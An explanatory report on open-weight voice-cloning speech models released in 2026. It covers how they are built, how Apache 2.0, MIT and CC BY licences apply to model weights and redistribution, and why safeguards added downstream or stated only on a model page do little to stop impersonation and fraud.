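# Open-weight speech-synthesis models: licences, redistribution and the limits of safeguards added downstream

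## What is published when a speech model is released

A text-to-speech (TTS) model turns written text into spoken audio. Screen readers and phone menus have used synthetic speech for decades, but for most of that time a company had to record and build each voice. Current models learn from very large collections of recorded speech, and many can do voice cloning, which means generating new speech that sounds like a particular person from a few seconds of that person talking, usually without further training. Developers now publish many of these models as files that anyone can download and run. The files often come under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, meaning that it allows use, change and redistribution for any purpose on light conditions.

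How much control a developer keeps after publishing a speech model depends on what the files contain. A "speech model" is a series of networks and programs, some of which are much easier to replace than others.

### The parts of a cloning system

The chain contains two kinds of material, weights and ordinary code. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training sets inside a neural network. There may be billions of them, and nobody can read them the way one reads a program. Ordinary code is text that one programmer wrote and another can edit in minutes. ZONOS2, a 2026 model from the San Francisco company Zyphra, is a good example because the company describes each stage of the chain.

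Ordinary code first prepares the text for the network. A normaliser spells out what a reader would say aloud, so that "3 km" becomes "three kilometres", and the system then converts the result into symbols the network can take. Zyphra's previous model needed phonemes, the units of pronunciation, and wrong language labels or faulty pronunciation dictionaries caused errors. Its new model takes the raw bytes of the text. According to Zyphra's *ZONOS2*, this change substantially improved results in Chinese, Korean and Japanese and is especially important for covering languages with little training data.

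The main generative model comes next. In ZONOS2 it has 8 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design sends each step through only a fraction of the network, so about 900 million are active at a time. The model predicts audio tokens rather than sound. These tokens are entries in the codebooks of the Descript Audio Codec (DAC), a learned audio compressor. Each short slice of sound corresponds to a stack of tokens, from coarse to fine, which the model predicts step by step from the text, the tokens so far and a description of the speaker. To save time, it staggers the stacks so that each step predicts the coarse token for a new slice together with finer tokens for slices already under way. Within each slice, the coarse token still comes before the finer ones.

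Other developers build this stage differently. In *VoxCPM2*, the VoxCPM Team (2026) replace tokens with continuous values, which the model generates in the compressed space of their own audio network. *TontaubeV1* (2026) describes a chain of four transformers. The first sets the timing and most of the intonation, and three smaller ones each add a layer of acoustic detail. In both designs, the user downloads this stage as weights.

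The model takes the voice to be imitated as a separate input. A speaker encoder, itself a trained network with its own weights, converts the reference recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the person sounds. Zyphra trained ZONOS2 on its entire dataset eight times without any speaker information and introduced the embedding only in a short final phase, so the network could already produce speech before it learned to clone voices. The sample code for Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini*, a smaller related model, clones a voice in about a dozen lines. It loads a clip of 5 to 10 seconds, computes the embedding, combines it with the text, generates the tokens, decodes them and saves the file, without checking whose recording it is.

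Some models can also clone a voice by continuation. A VoxCPM2 user can supply a clip and its exact transcript, and the model continues the clip in the same voice.

The decoder, which also consists of weights, then turns the model's output into a waveform. In ZONOS2, the decoder is the second half of DAC and produces audio at 44.1 kHz, the sampling rate of a compact disc. VoxCPM2's decoder produces 48 kHz audio even though the system takes reference audio at 16 kHz, so a poor reference clip doesn't necessarily lead to poor-sounding speech.

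A speech model's preset voices can be data files rather than part of the model itself. The server specified in the model card for Zyphra's *ZONOS2* builds its voice menu by scanning a folder for audio files and saved embeddings. A user can therefore add a neighbour's voice in the same way as another preset, by putting a file in that folder.

The last component is the inference code, an ordinary program that loads the weights and passes data from one stage to the next. The installable Python package for VoxCPM2 is only 88 kB, and the two billion parameters are a separate download. This code can be replaced, as volunteers have done by rewriting VoxCPM's in C++ and Rust and for Apple's neural chips. *ZONOS2 — GGUF* offers Zyphra's weights in a format for a C++ program that runs the entire pipeline, including the speaker encoder, without Python. A check that a developer writes into the original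 Python code is not part of the weights, so loading them in a program like that does not bring the check with them.

### Open-weight, open-source and hosted

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters and run them on their own machine, whatever the licence permits. It is open-source if the licence also lets people use, change and pass on the model for any purpose, though some people reserve the term for releases that come with training code and an account of the training data. Companies and journalists often use the two terms interchangeably. Drama 3, whose weights the Palo Alto voice company Fish Audio released in October 2026, is open-weight but not open-source. *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that commercial use is free only for companies with total revenue under $500,000 a year, and that anyone who wants to run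 the model as a hosted voice service needs a separate licence.

A hosted model stays on its operator's servers. Users send text, and perhaps a reference clip, and receive audio. The French company Mistral had let people download every earlier Voxtral model, but in October 2026 it released Voxtral Mini TTS 3 only as a paid service, at $13 per million characters. According to Dina (2026), in *Fish Audio raises $52m to give voice AI away & charge enterprises*, Fish Audio released five models in a year and opened three of them, but kept S2.1 Pro, which clones a voice from a five-second clip, on its own servers.

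A speech model can be offered both as a download and as a hosted service, as Zyphra does with ZONOS2. When a customer clones a voice on Zyphra's cloud, the request passes through the company's computers, so Zyphra can refuse it, record it or close the account. When someone clones a voice at home with the downloaded files, Zyphra has no way of knowing.

Whether a model can clone voices is separate from how it is released. Soprano, a very small English model, is open-weight but has no cloning, so a fraudster could have it read out a script, but not in the voice of the victim's daughter. That protection is weaker than it looks, because people who have the weights can fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further on new recordings. The VoxCPM Team says that adapting VoxCPM2 to a specific speaker takes five to ten minutes of audio. Other architectures may need more, or may adapt poorly.

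### The field in late 2026

Bezzam and colleagues (2026) announced a new leaderboard for open TTS models on 30 September 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site where developers post model files. In the announcement, *Open TTS Leaderboard*, they called the pace of open-source releases "incredible". Open-weight models are still a minority of those ranked. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, which has listeners choose the more natural of two clips, included 15 of them among 84 models in June 2026. However, cfkydev's collection *tts* on Hugging Face shows 12.4 million downloads for Kokoro, a model with only 82 million parameters. LocalAI's *Model Gallery* lists Kokoro's weights as Apache-licensed.

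The table gives six open-weight releases. They are a selection and lean towards models that clone.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Clones a voice? | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS-0.6B (Alibaba) | January 2026 | 0.9 billion | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| VoxCPM2 (OpenBMB) | April 2026 | 2 billion | Yes, from a short clip | Apache 2.0 |
| ZONOS2 (Zyphra) | 2026 | 8 billion, 0.9 billion active | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
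| ZONOS3-Mini (Zyphra) | 2026 | 0.9 billion | Yes, from 5–10 seconds | Apache 2.0 |
| TontaubeV1 | September 2026 | 2.9 billion | Yes, from up to a minute | Tontaube Community Model License 1.0 |
| Soprano | In the llama.cpp program since October 2026 | 80 million | No | Apache 2.0 |

All of these models can run without a data centre. The weights of Qwen3-TTS-0.6B take up 2.5 GB. VoxCPM2 needs roughly 8 GB of graphics memory, and on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, it generates ten seconds of speech in about three seconds.

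Users give up little quality by choosing models they can download. According to the software company Pinggy, Breeze TTS 2, whose weights were released on 25 August 2026, has overtaken ElevenLabs' Eleven v3, a leading commercial model, in the Speech Arena ranking. Breeze's weights carry a research and non-commercial licence, Fish Audio sets a revenue cap, and Tontaube uses custom terms. A fair share of the stronger recent releases are therefore not under Apache 2.0, and developers who want to build on them face different legal terms.

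### Uses and misuses

Open speech models can let a person who expects to lose their speech to illness record themselves and later talk in something close to their own voice. People who cannot read a screen need speech in their own language, and commercial services do not cover every language equally well. Open models also differ widely in how well they handle particular languages. In the VoxCPM Team's own test, which used a speech recogniser to transcribe the output and counted wrong characters, VoxCPM2 had error rates of 2% in Khmer, 2% in Lao and 1% in Burmese, against 75%, 87% and 85% for Fish Audio's S2 Pro. S2 Pro did better in Arabic and Korean. Offline use helps where the connection is bad or the text is private. *A Closer Look at Phonon TTS* (Krizhevich, Mazare and colleagues, November 2026) presents a speech model from the company Gradium that runs on the user's own device.

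Misuse relies on the same abilities. Someone can clone a relative's voice to ask for money, clone a manager's voice to order a payment, or fake a recording of a politician. Zyphra's announcement of ZONOS2 includes samples labelled Trump, Obama and David Attenborough, with the Trump sample defending a character from a Japanese cartoon. The scripts are jokes, but the same steps would work with a serious script. Two technical details make the problem worse. On a set of English clips, the VoxCPM Team report a speaker-similarity score of 85.4 for VoxCPM2 and 61.3 for ElevenLabs, so by that automatic measure the free download copies a voice more closely than the commercial service. Zyphra also chose to have ZONOS2 stay faithful to the reference clip, including any background noise or distortion, which probably makes a forged phone call more convincing. A separate "stable" mode is available for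 users who want clean sound.

The VoxCPM Team write that it is "strictly forbidden" to use their model for impersonation, fraud or disinformation, and they recommend that users clearly mark AI-generated content. On the same page, they release the weights and code under Apache 2.0, which allows use for any purpose, and the model works the same for people who ignore the warning.

### The example bundle and five places for a safeguard

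Suppose a developer wants to provide more protection than a warning. She takes an Apache-licensed voice-cloning model that a company trained and adds a consent gate, which allows cloning only after the speaker has recorded a statement of consent; a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the audio that a matching detector can find; and a usage log, which records each cloning request. She then publishes the result, referred to here as the "example bundle", for anyone to download. The company that trained the model is upstream of her, and the people who download her version are downstream.

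A safeguard is any technical or procedural step meant to prevent, deter or trace misuse. A TTS system has five places to put one.

1. The weights. A developer can train the network so that the behaviour she wants is part of it, for instance so that all the speech it generates already carries a watermark.
2. A withheld part. She can publish everything except one component. Without a speaker encoder, a model that depends on one cannot take in a new voice, though it can still use embeddings that she supplies.
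3. The code around the model. Software of this kind, a wrapper, controls what goes in and what comes out and leaves the weights as they were.
4. The audio output. Once the decoder has produced a waveform, a further step can hide a watermark in it or attach a label to the file.
5. The server. An operator who hosts the model can require accounts, turn down requests and keep records on a machine that users do not control.

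In the example bundle, the wrapper contains both the consent gate and the code that adds the developer's watermark to the finished audio. The program can either write the log to the user's disk, where the developer never sees it, or send it to her. Sending it requires her to run a server, and the bundle then works fully offline only if she lets it skip the log.

If a developer adds a gate, a watermark and a log to a speech model but leaves the weights unchanged and withholds nothing from the release, the file that does the cloning is identical to the one upstream. Anyone can still download the upstream file without those safeguards.

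## What Apache 2.0 allows and what it asks of a redistributor

The company that trained an Apache-licensed speech model gives anyone who downloads it permission to use it and pass it on. The developer of the example bundle needs that permission to publish a model she did not train. The licence also limits the terms she can attach to the model.

The non-profit Apache Software Foundation published Apache 2.0 in January 2004, long before anyone shared trained weights on today's scale. It has since become the usual choice for open models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) looked at the top 500 models and found 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT, the next most common permissive licence.

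### The copyright and patent grants

Under copyright law, acts such as copying a work or making new versions of it require the owner's permission. Section 2 of the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) gives permission to copy the work, prepare derivative works, display and perform it in public, sublicense it and distribute it. *Licence Profile*, a legal commentary on the text, notes that this wording lists each of the exclusive rights in the US Copyright Act, which makes it less ambiguous than the older BSD licence's "redistribution and use". The permission comes from every "Contributor", roughly anyone who owns copyright in part of the work. If Alibaba accepted a volunteer's patch into the code for Qwen3-TTS, a user would hold licences from both the volunteer and Alibaba.

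The grant is free, worldwide, "perpetual" (it has no end date) and "irrevocable" (the licensor cannot take it back from someone who has it). If Alibaba learned next year that fraudsters favoured Qwen3-TTS, it could delete the files from its own pages and release the next version under a stricter licence. But people who already had a copy could keep using it and, because the grant includes distribution, keep giving it to others. California's rule that certain providers must revoke a licence in some circumstances is hard to reconcile with an irrevocable grant.

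The Apache 2.0 copyright licence is irrevocable, but it allows redistribution only "provided that" the redistributor meets its conditions. No clause ends the copyright licence on breach, but anyone who distributes copies without meeting the conditions does so without permission, and the copyright owner can sue for infringement. A US appeals court read "provided that" this way in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), which concerned a different open-source licence.

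Section 3 covers patents, because a company could license the copyright in its code and still hold a patent on the method the code uses. Each contributor therefore also licenses the patents that its own contribution necessarily infringes, either alone or together with the work it was added to. The Apache Software Foundation's *Frequent Questions about Apache Licensing* explains that this includes patents the contributor acquires later, but that combining the contribution with other software afterwards does not extend the licence to further patents. This leaves a small gap for the example bundle. If Alibaba held a patent on running a cloning model together with a watermark (an invented case), the licence would cover running the model but not the developer's combination of the two.

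A user who files a suit claiming that Qwen3-TTS infringes one of their patents loses their patent licence for Qwen3-TTS on the day they file. Their copyright licence continues, so they may still copy the files, but they have no protection if using them infringes a contributor's patent.

### Conditions on passing copies on

The four conditions in section 4 of the licence apply only to those who distribute copies of the model. Someone who runs it at home or inside a business has no conditions to meet, and neither does a company that keeps the weights on its server and sends customers only audio.

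1. Every recipient must get a copy of the licence.
2. Files that the redistributor changed must carry a prominent notice of the change.
3. Copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices must stay in the source form of any derivative work, except where they concern a part that the redistributor left out.
4. If the original came with a text file called NOTICE, the redistributor must pass on the attribution notices in it. She can put them in a NOTICE file of her own, in the documentation or source, or on a screen where the program normally shows such credits.

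In the third condition, "source" form means the form people prefer for making modifications, and "object" form means anything a mechanical process produces from it. For a program, the source is the text and the object is the compiled file. The distinction is less clear for a speech model. The full-precision weights look like the source form because people who adapt a model start from them, but one could argue for the training data and training code instead. The answer matters little because Apache 2.0 never requires anyone to hand over the source.

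Programmers usually put the notice that a file has been changed in a comment at the top. The common formats for weights have a header with room for such a notice, but many redistributors use a separate document. ByteDance and Tsinghua University did this for ChatTS, their fine-tune of an Alibaba language model. Their NOTICE credits Alibaba Cloud, names the base model, and lists the two code files and the README that they changed. OpenDatalab's *MinerU-HTML / NOTICE* (2025) is only 263 bytes long and has one copyright line for Alibaba's original and another for the modifications and additional training.

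The ChatTS notice also includes an instruction to redistributors to keep the NOTICE file "intact". But Apache 2.0 lets redistributors leave out notices that no longer apply, and the contents of a NOTICE file are "for informational purposes only". The developer of the example bundle therefore cannot use a NOTICE file to require redistributors to keep her consent gate.

### Names, warranties and liability

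Section 6 grants no right to use the licensor's trademarks or product names, except as is customary in describing where the work came from. For its own marks, the Apache Software Foundation accepts a name like "SuperWonderServer powered by Apache" and rejects "Apache SuperWonderServer". By the same reasoning, the developer may write that her bundle uses Qwen3-TTS, but should ask Alibaba before calling it "Qwen3-TTS Secure". If she holds a trademark in the bundle's name, the same clause means that people who remove the gate and republish the rest will need a different name.

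Under sections 7 and 8, contributors provide the work "as is", without promising that it functions or that it doesn't infringe other people's rights. Users alone must judge whether it is appropriate to use or redistribute it. Contributors owe users no damages unless the law requires otherwise, for example after deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Hosted services often give their customers more protection. The law firm Reed Smith's *Who's liable if your AI model generates infringing content* explains that many closed-model providers agree to cover customers sued for infringement over the model's output, typically on condition that they use the provider's filters. Those customers therefore have a financial reason to leave a safeguard on that people running Apache-licensed weights at home do not have.

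These disclaimers apply between a contributor and the person who accepts the licence. Apache 2.0 does not limit the claims of people who never accepted it, such as a woman whose voice a fraudster clones and her father, whose bank account the fraudster then empties. Whether they have a claim against anyone besides the fraudster depends on other law.

Section 9 also lets a redistributor offer support, a warranty or an indemnity that the upstream licensor does not, and charge for it, but only on her own behalf. The developer could, for example, sell a broadcaster a guarantee that her detector will find her watermark. If the broadcaster made a claim against Alibaba because of that guarantee, she would have to cover Alibaba's costs.

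### Derivative works and separable works

The closing paragraph of section 4 lets a redistributor set her own terms for her modifications and for a derivative work as a whole, as long as she still complies with the licence for the original. The licence defines a derivative work as one based on the original whose changes, taken together, amount to "an original work of authorship". According to O'Reilly's *The Apache License, v1.1 and v2.0*, this is close to the ordinary meaning in copyright law. The definition excludes works that "remain separable from" the original or "merely link" to its interfaces, the commands through which other programs use it. Programmers wrote this with software libraries in mind, so applying it to speech models takes some interpretation.

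A program clones a voice with Qwen3-TTS by passing the text, a reference clip and its transcript to one function, `generate_voice_clone`. A developer can add a consent gate as a wrapper, a separate file that checks the speaker's statement and then calls that function. Because the wrapper only links to an interface, it is not a derivative work, and she may license it however she likes. If she instead wrote the check into Alibaba's function, she would be distributing a modified version of Alibaba's file and would have to mark the change and keep the notices. The wrapper gives her more legal freedom, but users can bypass it by calling the function directly.

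A wrapper's developer may not need to distribute the model. The Python package from Qwen (2026) is about 114 kB and downloads the weights by name when a program first loads them. If the developer published only her own code with instructions to install that package, each user's computer would download Alibaba's files from someone else. Section 4's conditions would not apply to her because she would not be distributing copies of those files. The example bundle includes the weights, so the conditions do apply.

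Qwen's model page listed 19 fine-tunes of the small cloning model. The description of one of them, zenlm's *zen3-tts-0.6B*, credits the Alibaba base model and the Apache licence. Fine-tuning changes numbers throughout the file, and nobody can afterwards separate the new work from the old, so most people treat the result as a derivative work. It may not be a "work of authorship", though, because a person chooses the recordings and settings but an optimisation program calculates the changes. If that is too little human authorship, the fine-tune is a modified copy. The duties would stay much the same, because section 4 covers copies "with or without modifications". But the fine-tuner would have a weaker basis for adding her own terms, since she would have no original work to attach them to.

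The same page listed four adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that the user loads alongside the base model. An adapter published alone contains none of Alibaba's weights, which is a reason to call it separable. But its maker trained it for that particular base model, and it does nothing without it. The definition does not settle whether such an adapter is separable. If someone merges the adapter into the base weights and publishes a single file, that file is in the same position as any other fine-tune.

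Quantising a model means storing each number with fewer bits, so that the file is smaller and runs on cheaper hardware. *Qwen3-TTS 12Hz 0.6B*, one of many such conversions, reduces the main model and speaker encoder to 1.3 GB. Because a script does the rounding, the result looks like the original in what the licence calls "Object" form, the product of a "mechanical transformation". The phoonnx project, which converted a sister model to another format, describes its role in much the same way and credits the weights, the architecture and the nine preset voices to Alibaba's team. Anyone who converts a model must pass on the licence and any NOTICE, and would be wise to mark the files as converted, but has added nothing original on which to base new terms.

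People sometimes combine two models with the same architecture, for instance by averaging their weights. Each weight in the merged model then depends on both originals, so whoever merges them needs permission for both and must meet both sets of conditions. If both originals are Apache-licensed, this means including both sets of notices. If one has a non-commercial licence, the Apache licence on the other does not make commercial use of the merged model lawful.

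### A checklist for the example bundle

Suppose the developer has built her bundle on the 0.6B Qwen3-TTS cloning model. The Qwen Team released the models and tokenizers under Apache 2.0 (*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, 2026). Ecosyste.ms' index entry for Alibaba's code repository (*Qwen3-TTS*, 2026) lists a README and a LICENSE file but no NOTICE. The weights are in a separate repository on Hugging Face, so she should check there too. If neither repository has a NOTICE, the fourth condition does not apply.

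| Part of the bundle | What she must do | Terms she may set |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's weights, unchanged | Include the Apache licence, keep existing notices, pass on any NOTICE | No clear basis for any of her own |
| Alibaba's inference code, unchanged | The same | No clear basis for any of her own |
| Alibaba's inference code, if she edits it | The same, and mark each changed file | Her own terms for the changes |
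| Consent gate, watermark code and log, in separate files | Nothing under Alibaba's licence, but follow the licence of any library she uses | Any she likes |
| Name and description | Credit Qwen3-TTS without suggesting that Alibaba made or endorses the bundle | Her own name, including a trademark |

The developer can set strict terms for her own files, such as forbidding people to use the gate's code commercially or to distribute it with the check disabled. She may also publish terms for the bundle as a whole, but they cannot take away the permission that Alibaba gives everyone for the weights. Section 2 lets her sublicense the weights, so she might try to offer them on narrower terms. A recipient would still receive the Apache text with them and could rely on Alibaba's own grant.

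The uploader aiseosae has published a repackaged Qwen3-TTS model under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, on a page that tells users to respect Alibaba's terms for the base model. A company that wants to use the base model commercially can download it from Alibaba. The Apache Software Foundation likewise says that someone who modifies Apache-licensed code may choose another licence for the result but has to acknowledge the original, which remains under Apache 2.0 even if they have rewritten every line.

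The developer should also avoid calling her terms "Apache 2.0, no impersonation". Anyone may edit the Apache text to make a new licence, but the Foundation does not accept names such as "Apache License with such-and-such clause". She should label Alibaba's files as Apache-licensed and put her own rules in a separate document that covers her own files.

A recipient can then take the weights out of the folder, delete the gate and use the model in a commercial product. If he passes the weights on, he must include the licence and the notices. If he clicked to accept the developer's terms before downloading, the developer may have a contract claim against him, but normally not against someone who got the weights from him or from Alibaba without agreeing to anything.

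If the wrapper's developer also licenses it under Apache 2.0, a recipient who removes the gate from the code and republishes it must mark the file as changed, but doesn't have to state that the gate was removed. This duty doesn't apply if the recipient leaves out the wrapper's files entirely, because he hasn't modified anything.

She could also offer her gate to Alibaba for inclusion in the official code. Under section 5, her contribution would be licensed under Apache 2.0 with no additional terms, unless she explicitly said otherwise or had a separate agreement with Alibaba. The gate would then reach many more people, since the small cloning model had 534,049 downloads in the month recorded on its page. But Alibaba could later remove the gate, and anyone else could remove it from their own copy.

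### What the licence leaves out

Apache 2.0 does not restrict what a model is used for. A hospital and a telephone fraudster may copy and modify it on the same terms. Open-source licences generally have no such restrictions, because the Open Source Initiative, which approves them, does not allow discrimination against fields of endeavour. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* points out that none of the traditional licences the Initiative has approved can restrict a model to particular applications.

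Apache 2.0 does not require redistributors to keep a safeguard. If Alibaba had trained a watermark into Qwen3-TTS, a redistributor could train it out, publish the result and comply fully with the licence by noting that they had changed the file. The licence also does not require redistributors to report misuse they learn of, keep records of who downloads the model or replace an old version when a safer one comes out.

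A redistributor may drop the original developer's warnings. The ban on impersonation in *VoxCPM2* is hard to read as one of the copyright, patent, trademark or attribution notices that the licence requires redistributors to keep, so a site that mirrors the model can leave it out. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Qwen's model cards do not mention it.

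None of this gives a fraudster a legal defence. Apache 2.0 gives him permission only from people who hold copyright or patents in the model, not from the person whose voice he clones, and fraud remains a crime whatever software he used. The missing terms matter mainly to Alibaba and the developer, who can't sue him for breach of the Apache licence because he used the model to deceive someone.

### MIT and CC BY 4.0

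The MIT licence is a few paragraphs long. Legaltech News (2025) groups it with BSD and Apache 2.0 as a permissive licence whose users may copy, modify and distribute the work if they include the copyright notice. They must also include the permission text. The licence doesn't require users to mark changes, and it contains no express patent licence. It also doesn't contain the words "perpetual" or "irrevocable". A licensor who tried to withdraw an MIT licence from people already relying on it would probably struggle in court, but could argue that the licence is revocable, an argument that Apache 2.0 rules out.

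Some developers release weights under CC BY 4.0, which Creative Commons wrote for texts, pictures and data and advises against using for software. Anyone who shares the material must credit the creator, link to the licence and indicate any changes. The licence is irrevocable, but a user's rights end automatically if they breach it, and return automatically if they correct the breach within 30 days of discovering it. A redistributor who forgets to give credit can therefore lose the right to use the model as well as to share it. The original developer cannot use this clause to stop misuse, because CC BY, like Apache 2.0, does not restrict the purposes for which the model is used. A scammer who only plays the audio over the phone has probably not breached the licence.

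CC BY also forbids a redistributor to add terms that restrict what recipients can do under the licence. The same rule covers technical locks that have this effect, if copyright law forbids people to break them. A developer who encrypted CC BY weights so that they would run only behind her consent gate might therefore breach the licence. Apache 2.0 has no such rule, so she could do this with Qwen3-TTS.

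### Whether copyright protects weights at all

The conditions in section 4 depend on copyright. The licence defines the "Work" as a work of authorship and the "Licensor" as the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorised. The inference code easily qualifies as a work of authorship because people wrote it. There is no settled precedent on whether weights qualify, and there are serious reasons to think they fall outside copyright.

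US copyright law protects only what a human authored. The computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that weights probably fail this test, because developers gather data and let training adjust the numbers until the model behaves as they want. They add that weights are functional, and the US Copyright Act doesn't protect procedures, systems or methods of operation, however they are written down. Copying an entire compiled program is infringement even though programs are functional too. Henderson and Lemley reject the comparison with downloading an entire weights file, and there is a good reason to do so, since a compiled program is translated from text that programmers wrote and weights are not.

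The opposite view relies on the developer's choice of data, algorithms and parameters, but according to *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024), it remains an open question whether those choices are enough to make the trainer an author. The same paper raises the possibility that weights, if they are a compressed form of the training data, may count as a copy or a derivative work of the recordings. The owners of those recordings could then have rights in the file whether or not Alibaba does. Europe has a separate right that protects investment in databases, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* considers whether weights could qualify.

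If nobody owns copyright in the weights, anyone may copy them without a copyright licence. A redistributor who left out the Apache text and Alibaba's notices would not infringe copyright in the weights, but would still need to comply with the licence for the code and documentation. Alibaba could try to enforce the conditions as a contract, but it would first have to show that there was one, and people can usually download an Apache-licensed file without agreeing to anything. A patent can cover a method of generating speech even if copyright does not cover the weights.

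The loss would be small for Apache-licensed models, because the upstream developers asked for little more than notices. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, the open-source lawyer Richard Fontana calls it "fairly straightforward" to apply permissive terms to models. A redistributor can include a licence file and a few lines of credit with little effort, and has no good reason to omit them and rely on a court ruling in its favour.

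The developer of the example bundle has more at stake if she changes the weights instead of only adding a wrapper. Suppose she fine-tunes them so that all the speech they generate carries a watermark, and publishes them on the condition that nobody trains the watermark out. Apache 2.0 allows her to set terms for her own modifications. But if copyright does not protect weights, it does not protect her version either, and a stranger who finds the file on another site can remove the watermark without infringing any copyright of hers.

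## Restrictions on use, and terms inherited from data and components

A developer who wants to forbid something that Apache 2.0 allows can choose a licence with a use restriction, which forbids certain purposes, such as commercial use or impersonation. Other developers keep a permissive licence and put the ban on the model's web page, or in a form that people accept before downloading. These approaches bind different people, although they look similar to someone skimming a model page.

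### Whom a ban reaches

Suppose a university publishes a voice-cloning model. A hobbyist posts a copy on his own page, and a call centre downloads the model from there. The university and the call centre have never dealt with each other.

A licence term is the restriction most likely to apply to a call centre that gets a model from a hobbyist. CC BY-NC 4.0, for example, permits copying only for non-commercial purposes. If the call centre uses the model to sell insurance, it is copying without permission, even if the hobbyist deleted the licence and the call centre never saw it. This assumes that copyright protects model weights, which is doubtful.

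It also assumes that breaking the term infringes copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about players who used bots in World of Warcraft against the game's terms, a US appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the forbidden act has some connection with the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Using bots had no such connection, although the players' computers copied the game into memory every time they ran it. Deceiving someone with a cloned voice may not have one either. In that case, the university would have to sue for breach of contract, but it has no contract with the call centre.

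Coqui, the company behind the XTTS voice-cloning models, required users to accept the terms of its Public Model License "as both strict obligations and conditions", so that a violation could be both a breach of contract and copyright infringement. The licence also limited the model's outputs to non-commercial use. This limit depends heavily on the contract, because a model's owner doesn't normally own the copyright in speech that other people generate with it. A radio station that receives an audio file from an XTTS user hasn't agreed to the licence.

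A statement of intended use is not binding by itself. *loudr-1*, a voice-cloning model, says that it "must not be used for deceptive impersonation", but its Apache 2.0 licence contains no such rule. *OpenF5 TTS Base*, published by mrfakename, acknowledges that its licence "permits broad usage" and says that "responsible application is advised". Microsoft's statement that its MIT-licensed VibeVoice is for research is likewise not binding by itself. Such statements can still serve as evidence in court that the publisher gave a warning or that a user knew of the risk. But someone who redistributes the model may omit the statement, in which case people who get the model from them may never see it.

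On some pages, developers state that using a model means agreeing to its terms. Darefsky writes in *echo-tts* that "by using this model" users agree not to mimic a real person's voice without explicit consent, but they don't have to click anything to accept. US courts generally enforce such terms only if the user had reasonable notice of them and did something that showed agreement. Another account has re-uploaded the model with the same wording, so at least some downstream users have had the chance to read it.

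A click-through condition makes a stronger contract, but only with the person who clicks. The developer of *Byrne-Speech*, a tiny English model, only asks people to share their contact information and plans to drop the requirement once the base model is finished. Genpio, which publishes a multilingual cloning model, reviews each request by hand, turns down people who don't identify themselves or state a use, and reserves the right to revoke approval. Revocation stops further downloads but doesn't delete existing copies, although the agreement could require the user to delete them. If the hobbyist had promised the university not to share the model, the university could sue him and ask the host to remove his copy, but the contract would not bind the call centre, which made no promise.

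A law against fraud applies to the university, the hobbyist and the call centre, regardless of what they have read or accepted. But prosecutors and victims enforce it, and the university has no say in when they do.

### An Apache label behind an acceptance page

Destined's *hurston-1* produces accented English speech for telephone lines, in a voice the user describes in words. It is harder to classify because its Hugging Face page gives the licence as Apache 2.0, but visitors must log in, accept conditions and agree to share their account information before they can open the files.

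If the acceptance page only requires people to identify themselves, it doesn't conflict with the Apache 2.0 licence, which governs what people may do with a copy and doesn't oblige anyone to hand out copies anonymously. A conflict would arise if the page also forbade a use such as impersonation, because the licence allows any purpose. The publisher could argue that accepting the page is a separate promise, enforceable as a contract. The downloader could reply that the model was labelled as Apache 2.0, and a court might well interpret the ambiguity against the publisher, who created it.

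A promise that a publisher requires from a downloader would not normally bind people who get the weights from that downloader under Apache 2.0. The publisher could make the downloader promise not to pass the weights on, but the model would then be Apache-licensed in little more than name.

The gate may be meant to record who takes the model rather than to restrict use. Destined's model was trained partly on real phone calls between its contributors and AI voice agents. The publisher appears to be Destined AI. According to Tech Square ATL's *Teaching Voice AI to Listen Better* (2025), that company collects voice recordings through a consent app and had more than 10,000 contributors by October 2025. A list of the accounts that took the model would help such a company answer contributors' questions about who has it, though the list would not include people who got the model from someone else.

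### The restrictions speech developers choose

Non-commercial terms are common among strong speech models. They cover the weights of F5-TTS, a voice-cloning model from 2024, and Mistral's downloadable Voxtral TTS. Pinggy warns that the two top-ranked downloadable models in its list are non-commercial "despite being called open source". The eighth, Higgs Audio V3 TTS, is also non-commercial. Licences can differ even within one model family. Ollama (2026), whose program runs models on a user's own computer, offers Gradium's English Phonon model under Apache 2.0 and the smaller French, German, Spanish, Portuguese and multilingual versions under CC BY-NC 4.0. A developer who tests a product in English and then adds French by changing one word in the command is therefore using a model with a non-commercial licence.

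A non-commercial term does little about misuse. A teenager who clones a classmate's voice to humiliate her doesn't break it, because he isn't doing it for money, while a company that sells audiobooks made with the model does, even if every narrator has consented in writing. The term makes more sense as a way to reserve paying customers for the developer or, as with F5-TTS, to comply with the terms of the training data.

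Custom community licences have a similar commercial purpose. The *TontaubeV1* licence allows research and some commercial use, with limits on revenue and on offering the model as a service. The developers say the licence is "not an open-source license". They built the model from Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, whose Apache 2.0 licence allows stricter terms on derivatives. Their inference code is under Apache 2.0. Fish Audio sets a revenue cap on its Drama 3 weights but has a looser arrangement for the free tier of its hosted service. Dina reports that the company asks anyone with more than $1m in revenue to talk to it before building on the free tier.

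Clauses against impersonation address misuse. Liu, Lee and Anumanchipalli (2026), in *StyleStream 2.0*, present a system that converts a speaker's voice, accent and emotion into someone else's within about half a second, fast enough for a live call. They plan to release the weights under a licence that prohibits "impersonation and other malicious applications". Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AudioCALM*, plan a research-use licence for a model that generates speech, music and other sounds, with a clause that prohibits voice cloning without consent as well as impersonation, harassment, fraud and surveillance. The difference in wording would matter for a man who clones his late father's voice to read bedtime stories. He deceives nobody, so he probably isn't impersonating anyone, but he may well be cloning without consent.

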